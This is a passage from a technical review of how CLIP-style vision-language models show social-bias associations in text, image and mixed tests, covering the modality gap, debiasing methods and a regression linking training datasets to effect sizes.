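| Women / men | + (2) | + (2) | + (1) | + (1) | 0.36 ± 0.46 |
| European / African Americans | + (3) | + (3) | + (1) | − (1) | 0.25 ± 0.55 |
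| Young / old people | + (1) | + (1) | − (1) | − (1) | 0.01 ± 0.74 |

Of the 20 averages, 17 are in the direction of the stereotype. The exceptions are age in both settings with image targets, and race in the image-target setting. The directions were largely the same with the older pleasant and unpleasant stimuli, so the new attribute lists probably don't explain the exceptions.

The results for flowers and instruments also vary less from model to model than those for race and age. Ghate and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of social concepts and their diversity across training datasets. The formula may also contribute, because its maximum is 2 and one standard deviation above the average for instruments is already 1.88, which leaves little room for higher scores. The race and age tests also use only six pictures per group, and the peculiarities of six faces may affect models differently.

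### Averages that hide the settings

Age has one test per setting, so the four settings count equally towards its average of 0.01, and the two negative averages must almost exactly cancel the two positive ones. For example, if the tests with photographs of people averaged −0.50, the tests with names would have to average about 0.51.

The standard deviation shows the size of the age effects better than the average does. Because the average is so close to zero, the standard deviation of 0.74 is also the typical distance of a result from zero (the root mean square). This distance is 0.61 for race and 0.59 for gender, so age has the largest effects of the three social categories when the sign is ignored, even though its average is the smallest. Some of this is probably noise, since randomly dividing twelve pictures into two groups of six typically gives a *d* about 0.58 away from zero.

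The race average of 0.25 mostly describes how the models embed text about race, because six of the eight race tests use names or group terms as targets. The negative image-target result counts for one eighth of this average, and would count for one quarter if the four settings were weighted equally.

That negative result also comes from only six pictures per group, which was too few for a stable sign in Steed and Caliskan's race test. Running the same twelve pictures through 131 models shows how consistently models respond to those pictures, but reveals little about how they would respond to other faces.

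### What the headline percentages count

Of the 3,406 results, 78.86% have a positive *d*, which Ghate and colleagues describe as consistent with human associations. A model with no relevant associations would still produce a positive *d* about half the time, so the baseline is 50%.

The percentage also includes the tests on flowers and instruments, which account for 1,048 of the results. Their averages are at least three standard deviations above zero, so nearly all of these results must be positive. If all 1,048 are, then 1,638 (69%) of the 2,358 results about people are also positive. That is well above half, but the results are not independent. The models share stimuli, and many share training data, so an unusual list of names could push 131 results in the same direction.

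A smaller share, 70.23%, reach a *d* of at least 0.2. After removing the flower and instrument tests in the same way, about 57% of the results about people reach it. This indicates that many of the effects are not negligible, but 57% is not the share that would pass a permutation test, because 0.2 is a threshold for effect size.

With the older attribute stimuli, the share was 67.88%, or 80 fewer results. Overall variance fell from 0.62 to 0.59 with the new stimuli. The fall looks small partly because the total includes differences between the five categories, such as flowers having higher scores than age, which better stimuli would not be expected to remove. The means and standard deviations in the table imply that these differences account for about 0.31 of the 0.59. If these differences stayed the same, the rest of the variance fell by about a tenth.

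### Women as the pleasant group

A positive gender score means that women are closer than men to pleasant stimuli. This order follows earlier research that found women more associated with pleasantness. Those findings concern liking, so a model that places women nearer to "joyful" could still place men nearer to "executive".

The headline count depends on the order of the groups. If Ghate and colleagues had put men first, all four gender averages would have been negative, and 13 of the 20 averages would have counted as stereotype-congruent instead of 17. A congruent result favours White or young people in the race and age tests but women in the gender tests, so the count does not measure disadvantage to any one kind of group.

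An appendix table in the same paper lists the male names, terms and pictures first. Under the formula, that order would make a positive *d* mean that men are more strongly associated with pleasantness. The main text consistently uses the opposite order. For instance, it specifies women as the first group and describes a falling gender score as a growing association between men and pleasantness. The table's order therefore probably differs from the one used in the analysis. If the calculation did follow the table, the finding on gender would be reversed in every setting. Others can check this in the code the researchers have released.

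### Comparing the models with people

Ghate and colleagues also list effect sizes from Implicit Association Tests on people. The gender figures are a range from a separate source.

| Test | People | Average of the model results |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Instruments / weapons | 1.66 | 1.49 |
| European / African Americans | 1.17 | 0.25 |
| Women / men | 0.02 to 0.44 | 0.36 |
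| Young / old people | 1.42 | 0.01 |

The human and model numbers for flowers and insects are nearly identical by coincidence, because the human number depends on variation among people and the model number depends on variation among words or pictures. Ghate and colleagues also warn against comparing the magnitudes directly, since the two kinds of test differ in robustness and in how much they depend on context.

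The direction of an effect is safer to compare, and the order of the categories can also be compared, with more caution. Ghate and colleagues write that flowers and instruments have the largest effects in the models, "as with humans". Their figures for people only partly support this. The human effect for age is larger than the effect for flowers, and the effect for race is nearly as large. In the models, the age and race effects are close to zero by comparison.

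The tests give only limited evidence that CLIP-style models have weaker social associations than people do. The average for age can't support that conclusion, because it combines effects in opposite directions. The results for race support it somewhat better, since the models' average for race is 18% of their average for flowers, compared with 87% in people. However, the human figure comes from one experimental procedure, while the model figure combines names, group terms and a few photographs.

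### Six tests on each encoder

*Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* reports six association tests on CLIP's text embeddings alone and the same six on its image embeddings alone. Four compare how strongly CLIP associates pleasantness with groups that differ in weight, skin tone, race or age. The other two test whether men are closer than women to science rather than the liberal arts, and to careers rather than family.

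*Supplementary Materials for Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli, 2025) lists the number of stimuli and counts a result as significant when a two-sided permutation test gives a p-value below 0.1. With twelve tests, about one significant result would be expected by chance.

The number of stimuli differs greatly between the two encoders, and so does the smallest effect that a test can detect. The table gives approximate thresholds, calculated from the normal-curve formula. (The supplement's column headings appear to swap the counts for groups and concepts, so the table follows the original picture and word tests.)

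| Test | Pictures per group | *d* needed, images | Sentences per group | *d* needed, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 10 | 0.74 | 10 | 0.74 |
| Skin tone | 7 | 0.88 | 5 | 1.04 |
| Race | 6 | 0.95 | 32 | 0.41 |
| Age | 6 | 0.95 | 8 | 0.82 |
| Gender and science | 40 | 0.37 | 8 | 0.82 |
| Gender and career | 40 | 0.37 | 8 | 0.82 |

Zhang and colleagues highlight an association between men and careers in the image embeddings, and associations involving race and gender-science in the text embeddings. They conclude that the two encoders contain different biases. For careers and race, however, the association was found in the setting with the more sensitive test. A *d* of 0.6 for race would be significant with 32 names per group but not with six photographs. The encoders could therefore have similar career and race associations even though the significant results differ.

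The gender-science results can't be explained this way. In the text embeddings, the effect was large, significant and negative. Men and science are the first items in their pairs, so a negative *d* means that the text encoder placed male words relatively closer to the liberal arts and female words relatively closer to science. This is the opposite of the usual stereotype, and of what Caliskan and colleagues found for mathematics and the arts in GloVe. In the image embeddings, the effect was small, positive and not significant, although the image test, with 40 pictures per group, could have detected a much smaller effect than the text test.

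Testing only the text encoder would show a strong association against the stereotype, while testing only the image encoder would show none. The text result depends on eight sentences per group, so it would be sensible to repeat the test with other words for men, women and science before drawing conclusions about CLIP in general.

### Removing bias from one side only

If the text and image encoders contain different associations, debiasing one (removing information about social groups from its embeddings) may leave the other unchanged. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* argues that debiasing only one encoder also harms the match between images and texts, and compares several debiasing methods.

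One of these methods, Biased-prompts, changes only the text embeddings. It uses texts that mention a social group to calculate which part of an embedding to suppress. The researchers' own method changes both text and image embeddings. It adds a small network after CLIP's two encoders to estimate the part of each embedding that concerns, say, gender and subtract it. Training pushes these parts to be similar for images and texts. It also brings together the embeddings of texts that differ only in the group, such as "This is a photo of a middle-aged white male" and the same sentence with "female".

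To measure the remaining bias, they searched a collection of faces with neutral descriptions such as "kind" and examined the first 1,000 results. Their measure, MaxSkew, is the natural logarithm of the most over-represented group's share divided by the share it would have if all groups were equally represented. For two genders, a MaxSkew of 0.218 means the more common one makes up 62% of the results. The table shows their average scores on FairFace, a dataset of labelled faces, converted to shares, along with zero-shot classification accuracy on ImageNet. Each cell lists the values for the original model, after debiasing text only, and after debiasing both text and images.

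| CLIP model | Share of the more common gender | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 62% → 59% → 54% | 68.3% → 65.1% → 68.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | 57% → 55% → 55% | 63.4% → 60.4% → 62.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | 60% → 61% → 56% | 75.6% → 73.2% → 75.4% |
| ViT-H/14 | 61% → 59% → 57% | 78.0% → 77.5% → 77.7% |

Debiasing text alone reduced accuracy by between 0.4 and 3.2 percentage points, while the joint method always reduced it by less than one point. Text-only debiasing also affected the search results inconsistently. It raised the share of the most common of three age groups from 64% to 72% with ViT-B/16, but lowered it from 65% to 59% with ViT-L/14.

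The FairFace comparison favors the joint method because it learned from other pictures in the same dataset. With ViT-B/32 on FACET, a separate set of full-body photographs, text-only debiasing reduced the gender skew more than the joint method did. Zhang and colleagues also had to recreate Biased-prompts with suggested prompts because its developers had not released the complete set.

The lost accuracy may not come from leaving the images alone. Another method, CLIP-clip, deletes the same dimensions from image and text embeddings. With ViT-B/32, it lowered accuracy by 3.8 points in the gender experiment on FairFace, compared with 3.0 for text-only debiasing. With ViT-B/16, text-only debiasing slightly improved one of the matching tasks, raising the share of captions whose correct photograph was among the first five results from 85.5% to 86.1%. The joint method reduced this share to 84.3%.

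There is also a geometric reason to doubt that changing only the text embeddings necessarily spoils classification. Suppose a simple method removes one direction from every text embedding, so that the new text vectors are at right angles to it. Whatever an image embedding contains along that direction then adds nothing to its dot product with any text. Removing the direction from the images as well would leave every dot product unchanged, so a classifier would choose the same label for each photograph. Biased-prompts uses a more complicated, calibrated projection, so the argument doesn't apply to it exactly.

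A better test of the researchers' explanation uses a version of the joint method that still changes both sides but no longer encourages the removed parts to match. With ViT-B/16 in the gender experiment, matching made little difference to accuracy, which was 67.8% without it and 68.1% with it, but it mattered more for reducing bias. In the race experiment, MaxSkew fell from 0.528 to 0.492 without matching and to 0.353 with it. In the age experiment, MaxSkew rose from 0.657 to 0.691 without matching and fell to 0.608 with it.

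## Why the settings disagree

Ghate and colleagues found that the average for age is positive with names and negative with photographs of people. The average for race is negative only in the image-target setting.

A likely reason for *d* to change sign between settings is that the two encoders represent the same groups differently, perhaps because photographs and captions carry different information about people. The modality gap, the best-known difference between images and texts in CLIP-style models, is a less likely reason because a constant gap cannot reverse the sign. Unreliable similarities within one encoder and the denominator of *d* may also contribute, though they explain differences in size better than changes of sign.

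### The modality gap

CLIP places images and texts in two separate regions of the shared space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the modality gap as the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. They measured its length at 0.82, using 5,000 photographs and captions from the public COCO collection. This is a large distance between two averages, since all embeddings have length one and two of them can be at most 2 apart.

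The gap has an odd effect on similarities.

| Pair | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated photographs | 0.47 |
| Two unrelated captions | 0.51 |
| A photograph and its own caption | About 0.30 |
| A photograph and an unrelated caption | About 0.15 |

Liang and colleagues report the first two numbers. The third follows from an average distance of 1.18 between a photograph and its caption, which Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) report in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*. The last follows from the first two and the length of the gap. By these numbers, two unrelated photographs are more similar to each other than a photograph is to its own caption. CLIP can still match images with captions, because the right caption only has to be closer than the other captions.

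Liang and colleagues trace the gap to both initialization and training. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and different random weights give a different cone, so the two encoders' outputs start apart. Training then keeps them apart. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, moving the image and text embeddings closer together raised the contrastive loss. In models trained from scratch, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 after ordinary initialization, and from 0.04 to 0.75 when the researchers removed nearly all of it before training.

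*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes of the modality gap, including insufficient training and an information bias in the training data. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) derives that training that starts with tight clusters produces a single gap vector at right angles to both image and text embeddings. For association tests, whether the gap is the same for every concept matters more than what caused it.

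### A constant gap cancels out

Suppose the gap is the same for every concept, so that each image embedding equals the matching text embedding plus a fixed offset *o*. A group direction is the difference between two averages, and the offset disappears from it:

$$(\bar{x} + o) - (\bar{y} + o) = \bar{x} - \bar{y}$$

The offset disappears from the attribute direction in the same way. The numerator of *d* is then the same in all four settings, by the product identity. The denominator doesn't change either, because an offset in the targets adds the same amount to every association score. The scores in the earlier example with two flowers and two insects were 0.030, 0.020, 0.000 and −0.010. Lowering all four by 0.025 leaves *d* at 1.90.

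A constant gap, however large, therefore predicts that the four settings will agree. Since they don't, the gap must vary between concepts. Rearranging the two group directions shows how:

$$g_{\text{image}} - g_{\text{text}} = (\bar{x}_{\text{image}} - \bar{x}_{\text{text}}) - (\bar{y}_{\text{image}} - \bar{y}_{\text{text}})$$

The right-hand side is the gap for group *X* minus the gap for group *Y*, so the encoders disagree about the groups by exactly as much as the two gaps differ.

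Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues measured this variation for the kinds of object labelled in COCO. On average, the gap for one kind of object had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the overall gap and a length of 0.88, so a component about 0.3 long must be specific to that kind of object. They call the gap approximately constant, which is reasonable for using texts to find the mistakes of image classifiers. But in association tests, a difference of 0.03 in similarity can produce a large *d*, so a specific component of 0.3 could easily make the settings disagree, although they did not measure the gaps for social groups.

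Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found that 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image and the average text lies along a single direction. The gap may still differ between individual concepts, because this result describes only the overall averages. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* that the difference between the averages explains most, but not all, of the mismatch between images and texts.

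### Where an offset does matter

The offset cancels only because *d* compares two groups. The single-category test (SC-EAT) has one group, so an offset can change the sign of its result. In the example, lowering every score by 0.025 moves the second flower from 0.020 to −0.005, which puts it closer to the unpleasant words. An offset might be why photographs of both White and Black people were closer to unpleasant words in the multilevel test described earlier.

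Zero-shot classification is also sensitive to an offset, because it compares one image with several texts. Sharma and Saxena subtracted the same vector, along the gap direction, from every image embedding. This changed 27% of the predicted labels and lowered average accuracy from 60.7% to 58.7%.

Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues found that the gap is only approximately at right angles to the variation among embeddings, so their finding need not conflict with that result, though it seems to. The cosines they measured average zero and typically differ from it by 0.06. If this also holds for texts, which lie about 0.70 from their average, shifting all images by the full gap would change a typical text's similarity to an image by about 0.03. At a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.03 makes one label about 20 times as probable as another.

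In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) could partly predict which labels gain from such a shift. They moved both images and texts half the gap towards each other. Labels whose texts had the lowest dot product with the gap vector then tended to receive the most predictions, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 over ten datasets.

Changing the gap between image and text embeddings can also affect how a model labels people. When Liang and colleagues widened it from 0.82 to 0.97, the share of faces that CLIP labelled as criminals or animals fell from 15.7% to 13.7% for White faces and from 1.1% to 1.0% for Black faces. A two-group *d* would probably have changed little, since it ignores offsets shared by both groups.

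An offset would also dominate any test that mixed images and texts within a comparison. In *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced text documents with screenshots of the same text and searched them with written queries. CLIP's ranking score (at most 1) was 0.22 with text alone and 0.36 with screenshots alone, but 0.02 when 99% of the documents were screenshots. The few remaining texts ranked first whether or not they were relevant. A test that used names for one group and photographs for the other would have the same fault, though none of the four standard settings does this.

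### Directions that differ between the encoders

The signs for age and race narrow the possible explanations. Each sign depends on a group direction and a valence direction, each of which comes from either the text encoder or the image encoder. All the tests use the same pleasant and unpleasant stimuli, so within one model each encoder's valence direction is the same for age, race and flowers.

For age, the sign of the effect depends on whether the targets are text or images, not on the modality of the attributes. The simplest reading is that the two encoders represent pleasantness similarly enough but place young and old people in opposite orders along it. The results for flowers and instruments are strongly positive in every setting, which supports the idea that the encoders represent pleasantness similarly.

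For race, the text and image encoders must differ in both their group directions and their valence directions. If only the group directions differed, the image-target test would have the same sign as the image-only test, and if only the valence directions differed, it would have the same sign as the text-only test. Its sign matches neither.

If all four directions lay along one line, even with some pointing opposite ways, each would amount to a positive or negative number. The product of the four results would then be a square, which cannot be negative, so the number of negative results would have to be even. Age meets this condition with two negative results, but race has only one, so the pattern for race requires at least two dimensions.

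The table gives an example with invented directions. The first axis could be anything that captions and photographs share, and the second could be something visual that captions seldom mention, such as lighting.

| | Text valence (1, 0) | Image valence (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| **Text group (1, 0)** | 1 (text-only) | 0.6 (text-target) |
| **Image group, as for race (−0.5, 1)** | −0.5 (image-target) | 0.5 (image-only) |
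| **Image group, as for age (−0.5, 0.2)** | −0.5 (image-target) | −0.14 (image-only) |

The second row reproduces the race pattern. On the first axis, the photographs of group *X* lean towards unpleasantness. An image-target test measures only this lean because the text valence direction is zero on the second axis. The image-only test also includes the second axis, where the photographs of *X* resemble the pleasant pictures. This resemblance contributes 0.8, which outweighs the −0.3 from the first axis. The third row uses the same two valence directions but has a smaller difference on the second axis, and it reproduces the age pattern.

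This reading is inferred from averages over 131 models, and the pattern may not hold in any single one. Suppose one model has an image-target result of −0.7 and an image-only result of −0.1, while another has 0.1 and 0.7. The averages are −0.3 and 0.3, which have opposite signs even though each model's two results have the same sign. Ghate and colleagues have released their data, so others could count how many models have one negative result for race.

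The small number of photographs also limits what we can conclude from the signs. For race, the image-only and image-target tests use the same twelve faces, so the difference between their results must come from the attributes. But with twelve other faces, both results might be positive. For age, the two negative results also come from one small set of faces, so they are not independent evidence.

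The negative image-target result for race might also depend on the template sentences around the pleasant and unpleasant words, since a neutral phrase reversed that sign in the multilevel test. Repeating the test with the words alone, without the templates, would be an easy way to check.

### Similarities that training never compared

*Cross the Gap* (Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues, 2025) argues that similarities within one encoder, which image-only and text-only tests use, are poorly calibrated. If two photographs each have a similarity of 0.30 with the same caption, their similarity with each other could be anywhere from −0.82 to 1, and no term in the loss determines where in that range it falls.

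They illustrated the problem with photographs of dogs and cats and the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. After they removed the photographs that CLIP ranked wrongly, CLIP ranked every remaining dog above every cat when the query was the text "a photo of a dog". When they used photographs of dogs as the queries instead, the mean average precision, which is 100% when all dogs come before all cats, was only 83.1%.

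The main experiment turned each query photograph into a text embedding. An algorithm adjusted an invented word after "a photo of" until the text encoder's output was close to the photograph's embedding. This changes an image-image comparison into a text-image one without adding information about the photograph.

| Model and task | Ordinary query | Converted query |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, finding similar images | 39.2% | 41.2% |
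| CLIP ViT-L/14, finding similar images | 52.0% | 55.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, zero-shot classification | 61.9% | 56.4% |
| SLIP ViT-B/16, finding similar images | 35.1% | 35.3% |

The same conversion helped when it produced a text-image comparison and hurt in classification, where it produced a text-text comparison. It hardly helped SLIP, whose training also compares different versions of the same image. Both results fit Mistretta and colleagues' explanation. They also found that converting captions into image embeddings improved the search for other captions of the same photograph from 37.7% to 40.6% with ViT-B/32. Li and colleagues' finding that CLIP searched screenshots of texts better than the original texts also fits this explanation.

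Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reject the theoretical argument for intra-modal misalignment because it considers only one caption. In two dimensions, an image with a similarity of 0.6 to a text at (1, 0) could lie at (0.6, 0.8) or (0.6, −0.8), so two such images could have a similarity to each other of 1 or −0.28. A second text at (0, 1) distinguishes the two positions, because its similarity is 0.8 with one and −0.8 with the other. In a space of 512 dimensions, an image's similarities to 512 texts in independent directions determine its position, and therefore its similarity to any other image located the same way.

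This proves that image-image similarities follow from image-text similarities, but only if the image-text similarities are known exactly. Training pushes them up or down without fixing exact values, and some differences between images may barely affect them. Suppose no text embedding has a component larger than 0.001 along some axis, while two images lie at 0.5 and −0.5 on it. The axis changes either image's similarity to any text by at most 0.0005, so the loss hardly constrains where the images lie on it, yet it lowers the similarity between the two images by 0.25. The images have definite positions, as Herzog and Wang argue, but training may have had little influence on some of those positions.

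Their experiments are more damaging to the original evidence. They repeated the test with dogs and cats using DINOv2 and DINOv3, which were trained on images alone. With photographs as queries, these models scored 81.8% and 84.3%, below the 87.1% of CLIP's ViT-B/16. A weakness that also appears in models trained without captions can't be a sign of CLIP's missing image-image term. They also compared SigLIP, which was trained only on image-text comparisons, with SigLIP 2, which adds an image-image objective. The two had nearly identical distributions of similarities and averaged 57.2% and 58.6% at finding similar images.

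Herzog and Wang think the task itself is ambiguous. A photograph of a dog on a sofa may resemble a cat on a sofa more than a dog on a beach, and a general image encoder should represent that similarity. To focus on the main object, they kept only the directions along which the names of ImageNet's categories differ most. This raised CLIP ViT-B/32's score from 41.6% to 49.0%, compared with 42.9% for Mistretta and colleagues' conversion, but it lowered the score by 2.3 points for finding street scenes with the same weather, where the background matters. They acknowledge that their experiments do not strictly disprove miscalibration, and the models they compare also differ in training data.

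An image-only *d* can be positive because one group's photographs resemble the pleasant pictures in some way unrelated to pleasantness. This holds whichever position is right. Mistretta and colleagues' position implies that an image-only score contains errors that an image-target score avoids, while Herzog and Wang's implies that the similarities are sound but reflect everything in the pictures, including the sofa.

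Dhimoïla and colleagues offer a way to separate these parts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks each embedding down into a few features from a long learned list. Some features responded to both images and texts and carried the alignment between them. Others responded to only one kind of input and accounted for the modality gap. Removing these single-input features closed the gap without harming performance. The second axis in the race example behaves like an image-only feature, since both text directions are zero on it. Without that axis, the image-only result would be −0.3 instead of 0.5 and would agree with the image-target result.

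Untrained similarities can't be the whole explanation, because the two mixed settings also disagree with each other, and both use image-text similarities, which training did adjust. For both age and race, the average is positive with text targets and negative with image targets.

### Information that does not cross between encoders

An encoder can also represent a fact in a form that image-text similarity does not use. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested whether CLIP connects attributes with the right objects by showing it pictures of simple shapes with two captions, such as "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere". CLIP chose the right caption 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

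Simple linear classifiers, trained to identify the colour of a given object from a single image or text embedding, chose correctly among eight colours 96% of the time for images and 100% of the time for texts. Both kinds of embedding therefore contained information about which object had which colour, but they encoded it in ways that did not match. Applying a linear transformation to the text embeddings improved the matching without changing the encoders.

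This is consistent with Mistretta and colleagues, because a trained classifier learns which directions matter for a question, while cosine similarity weights all directions equally. It also shows that the encoders can disagree even when each contains good information.

Binding could affect association tests when a stimulus contains more than one person or quality. The embedding of a photograph of an older woman with a laughing child may lie near "happy" whichever of them is laughing. If pictures of older people include more laughing children, an image-target test would show an association between older people and pleasantness. Portraits of one person avoid this, although a model can still mix up a face and its background. Koishigarina and colleagues tested colours and other simple attributes, so the effect on social groups is still a conjecture.

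### What pictures show and captions leave out

The embeddings of names and faces depend on different parts of the training data, even though every image has a caption. A first name's embedding depends mainly on photographs captioned with that name, while an unfamiliar face's embedding depends on the captions of similar photographs, most of which probably don't contain the name.

For example, old-fashioned names might occur mostly with historical portraits and obituaries, while unnamed older people appear at family celebrations. A model that learned both sets of captions perfectly would still give opposite results for age. This explanation fits the observed signs, but nobody has counted the relevant captions. Ghate and colleagues suggest that images convey richer and more nuanced information about age than texts do. That would explain why the results differ, but not why older people get the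 more favourable results in photographs.

Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, also give reasons to expect pictures and words to differ. They cite a 2025 study that found that the shift to image- and video-based social media amplifies stereotypes. A picture makes the link between a role and a kind of person concrete and memorable. A photograph of a nurse has to show a particular person, while the caption "a nurse" can leave gender and age open.

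If pictures carry stronger stereotypes, tests with photographs should give larger positive results than tests with names. The averages for age show the opposite, as does the image-target average for race. But the argument is about which people appear in which roles, while these tests measure associations with pleasantness. A test of gender and occupation would be a fairer check of the argument.

Captions also tend to omit what their writers consider normal, as Hausladen and colleagues' results for White faces suggested. A made-up set of captions shows how these omissions could make the settings disagree.

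| | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Photographs of happy occasions | 600 | 600 |
| Captions that mention race | 20 | 200 |
| Happy occasions among those captions | 5 | 100 |

Here, 60% of each group's photographs show happy occasions, so an image-target test should find little difference. But only 25% of captions containing the word "White" describe happy occasions, compared with 50% of those containing "Black". A text-only test with group terms would therefore favour Black people, purely because of when caption writers mention race.

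The actual averages for race are the opposite, positive for text targets and negative for photographs with text attributes. Omission may still affect the word "White", but it doesn't explain this pattern in any simple way. Two of the three text tests for race use first names, which captions can include without mentioning race. Separate results for names and group terms would help, since omission should affect the terms more than the names.

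Captions usually mention far less than their images contain, and this omission may help create the modality gap. Koishigarina and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the gap to this imbalance of information.

### The spread in the denominator

The denominator of *d* is always positive, so it can change the size of a single result but not its sign. The spread of scores probably differs between settings. Varied expressions and backgrounds in photographs of people may widen the spread, while template sentences that repeat the same names may narrow it. For example, if two groups differ by 0.010 in average association score, *d* is 1.41 when the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.005, but 0.49 when the standard deviation is 0.020.

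The denominator of *d* can, however, reverse the sign of an average over several models. Suppose one model has a difference of 0.020 between the groups and a *d* of 0.4, and another has a difference of −0.010 and a *d* of −0.8. The average difference is 0.005, but the average *d* is −0.2. The second model has more weight in the average *d* because its scores vary less within each group. Some of the reversals over 131 models could have arisen this way, so the differences are worth publishing alongside *d*.

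### Comparisons that would separate the causes

The most useful comparisons change one thing at a time. For instance, a text-only test and a text-target test share their targets, while a text-only test and an image-only test share neither targets nor attributes.

| Compare | Held constant | What a change of sign would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only with image-target | Pleasant and unpleasant words | The names and the faces represent the groups differently |
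| Image-only with image-target | Photographs of the groups | The words and the pictures represent pleasantness differently |
| Names as text with screenshots of the names | The names themselves | The encoders treat the same content differently |
| Image-only before and after removing image-only features | All photographs | The original result came from visual features that texts lack |

Ghate and colleagues' averages for age and race already give the first two comparisons. Repeating these comparisons with at least 40 faces per group would show whether the reversals depend on a few photographs.

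Screenshots of names would help to separate the effect of the encoder from the effect of its input, since a screenshot of a name has the same content as the typed name. If the screenshot and the typed name give associations with the same sign, and a photograph of a face gives the opposite sign, the reversal probably comes from what faces show. If the screenshot and the typed name give opposite signs, the encoders are a likelier cause. The screenshots should all have the same font, size and background.

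Running the image-only test on DINOv2 would be a useful control for language, because DINOv2 was trained without captions. If it also places older faces closer to the pleasant pictures, CLIP's captions are not needed to explain the result. If it doesn't, language supervision becomes a more plausible cause, although the two models were also trained on different images.

Another check is to test models trained only on Conceptual 12M, whose captions leave out people's names. If names in captions cause the positive result for age, it should shrink or disappear in these models, while the negative result for faces should remain. Comparing these models with others trained on the same images with the names left in would rule out other differences between datasets as the cause.

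## Which training choices go with higher scores

Ghate and colleagues tested 131 models and found that a model's training dataset predicts its effect sizes (*d*), while its architecture and number of parameters hardly do. They compared finished models, and their result combines tests about flowers with tests about people. Other researchers trained new models on altered data, which gives firmer evidence about causes, but they measured links between gender and occupation rather than links to pleasantness.

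### A regression on 3,406 effect sizes

Ghate and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects regression, which separates effects common to all the tests from effects that vary between groups of tests. A group is one category of test in one setting, such as race in image-only tests. Five categories and four settings make 20 groups. (The paper's text gives 16, but the group sizes in its results imply 20.) For result *i* in group *j*, the equation is

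$$d_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{data}} + \beta_{\text{arch}} + \beta_1 P + \beta_2 N + u_{0j} + u_{1j}P + u_{2j}N + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

*P* is the logarithm of the number of parameters, and *N* is the logarithm of the number of image-text pairs in the dataset. Both are rescaled to a standard deviation of one. The β terms are the same for every group. The *u* terms give each group its own average score and its own response to *P* and *N*, and ε is the remaining error.

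Each family of datasets has a coefficient that compares it with Conceptual 12M (CC12M). Ghate and colleagues chose CC12M as the reference because they expected its curation, which removed people's names, to produce the least bias.

| Predictor | Coefficient | 95% interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFN | 0.608 | 0.380 to 0.835 | < 0.001 |
| CommonPool | 0.399 | 0.191 to 0.608 | < 0.001 |
| Merged-2B | 0.396 | 0.145 to 0.646 | 0.002 |
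| WebLI | 0.387 | 0.149 to 0.625 | 0.001 |
| DataComp | 0.360 | 0.149 to 0.571 | 0.001 |
| OpenAI's data | 0.351 | 0.161 to 0.541 | < 0.001 |
| LAION | 0.333 | 0.125 to 0.541 | 0.002 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.314 | 0.096 to 0.532 | 0.005 |
| YFCC15M | 0.233 | 0.025 to 0.441 | 0.028 |
| Dataset size | 0.062 | 0.004 to 0.121 | 0.037 |
| Number of parameters | 0.010 | −0.025 to 0.045 | 0.589 |

DFN stands for Data Filtering Networks, neural networks that select well-matched image-text pairs from CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs from the web. According to the regression, *d* is 0.608 higher for a model trained on DFN data than for a model of the same architecture and size trained on CC12M, and 0.275 higher than for one trained on LAION.

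Using a significance threshold of 0.01, Ghate and colleagues found significant effects for eight dataset families and no architecture families. They also report no significant effect of dataset size, but its p-value of 0.037 would pass the more common threshold of 0.05, and the coefficient is positive. The evidence that dataset size makes no difference is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the number of parameters.

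The reference dataset, CC12M, is a weak point because it probably represents only one or two models. Ghate and colleagues took most of their models from OpenCLIP. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) studied 194 models from the same collection, and its list of datasets used by at least three models does not include CC12M. If the reference models have unusually low scores, every coefficient in the table is too high. Comparisons among the other datasets avoid this problem and show much smaller differences. Apart from DFN, the families that met the threshold all lie between 0.314 and 0.399.

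The p-values are probably too small as well. Each model contributes 26 results, and the equation has no term for the individual model, so it treats them as 26 separate pieces of evidence about the dataset. A model that scores unusually high on several tests for a reason unrelated to its dataset would count several times. The evidence about datasets comes from only 131 models and 26 datasets.

### Flowers and people in the same outcome

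Tests of flowers and instruments account for 31% of the results, and the regression gives a dataset the same coefficient for these tests as for the tests about people. If DFN models exceeded CC12M models by 1.3 on the eight tests of flowers and instruments, an average difference of 0.608 would leave a difference of only about 0.30 on the 18 tests about people. A high coefficient may therefore partly reflect how well a model has learned ordinary valence, such as that flowers are pleasant and weapons are not.

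The random effects suggest that groups of tests with higher average scores also tend to show a larger increase with dataset size (estimated correlation about 0.8). Combined with the average scores for each category, these estimates imply that an increase of one standard deviation in log dataset size goes with a *d* about 0.17 higher for flowers and instruments, but with almost no change in the average test about people. These figures are rough because the random effects have large standard errors. The same calculation isn't possible for DFN or LAION because the equation doesn't let the coefficients for individual datasets vary between groups.

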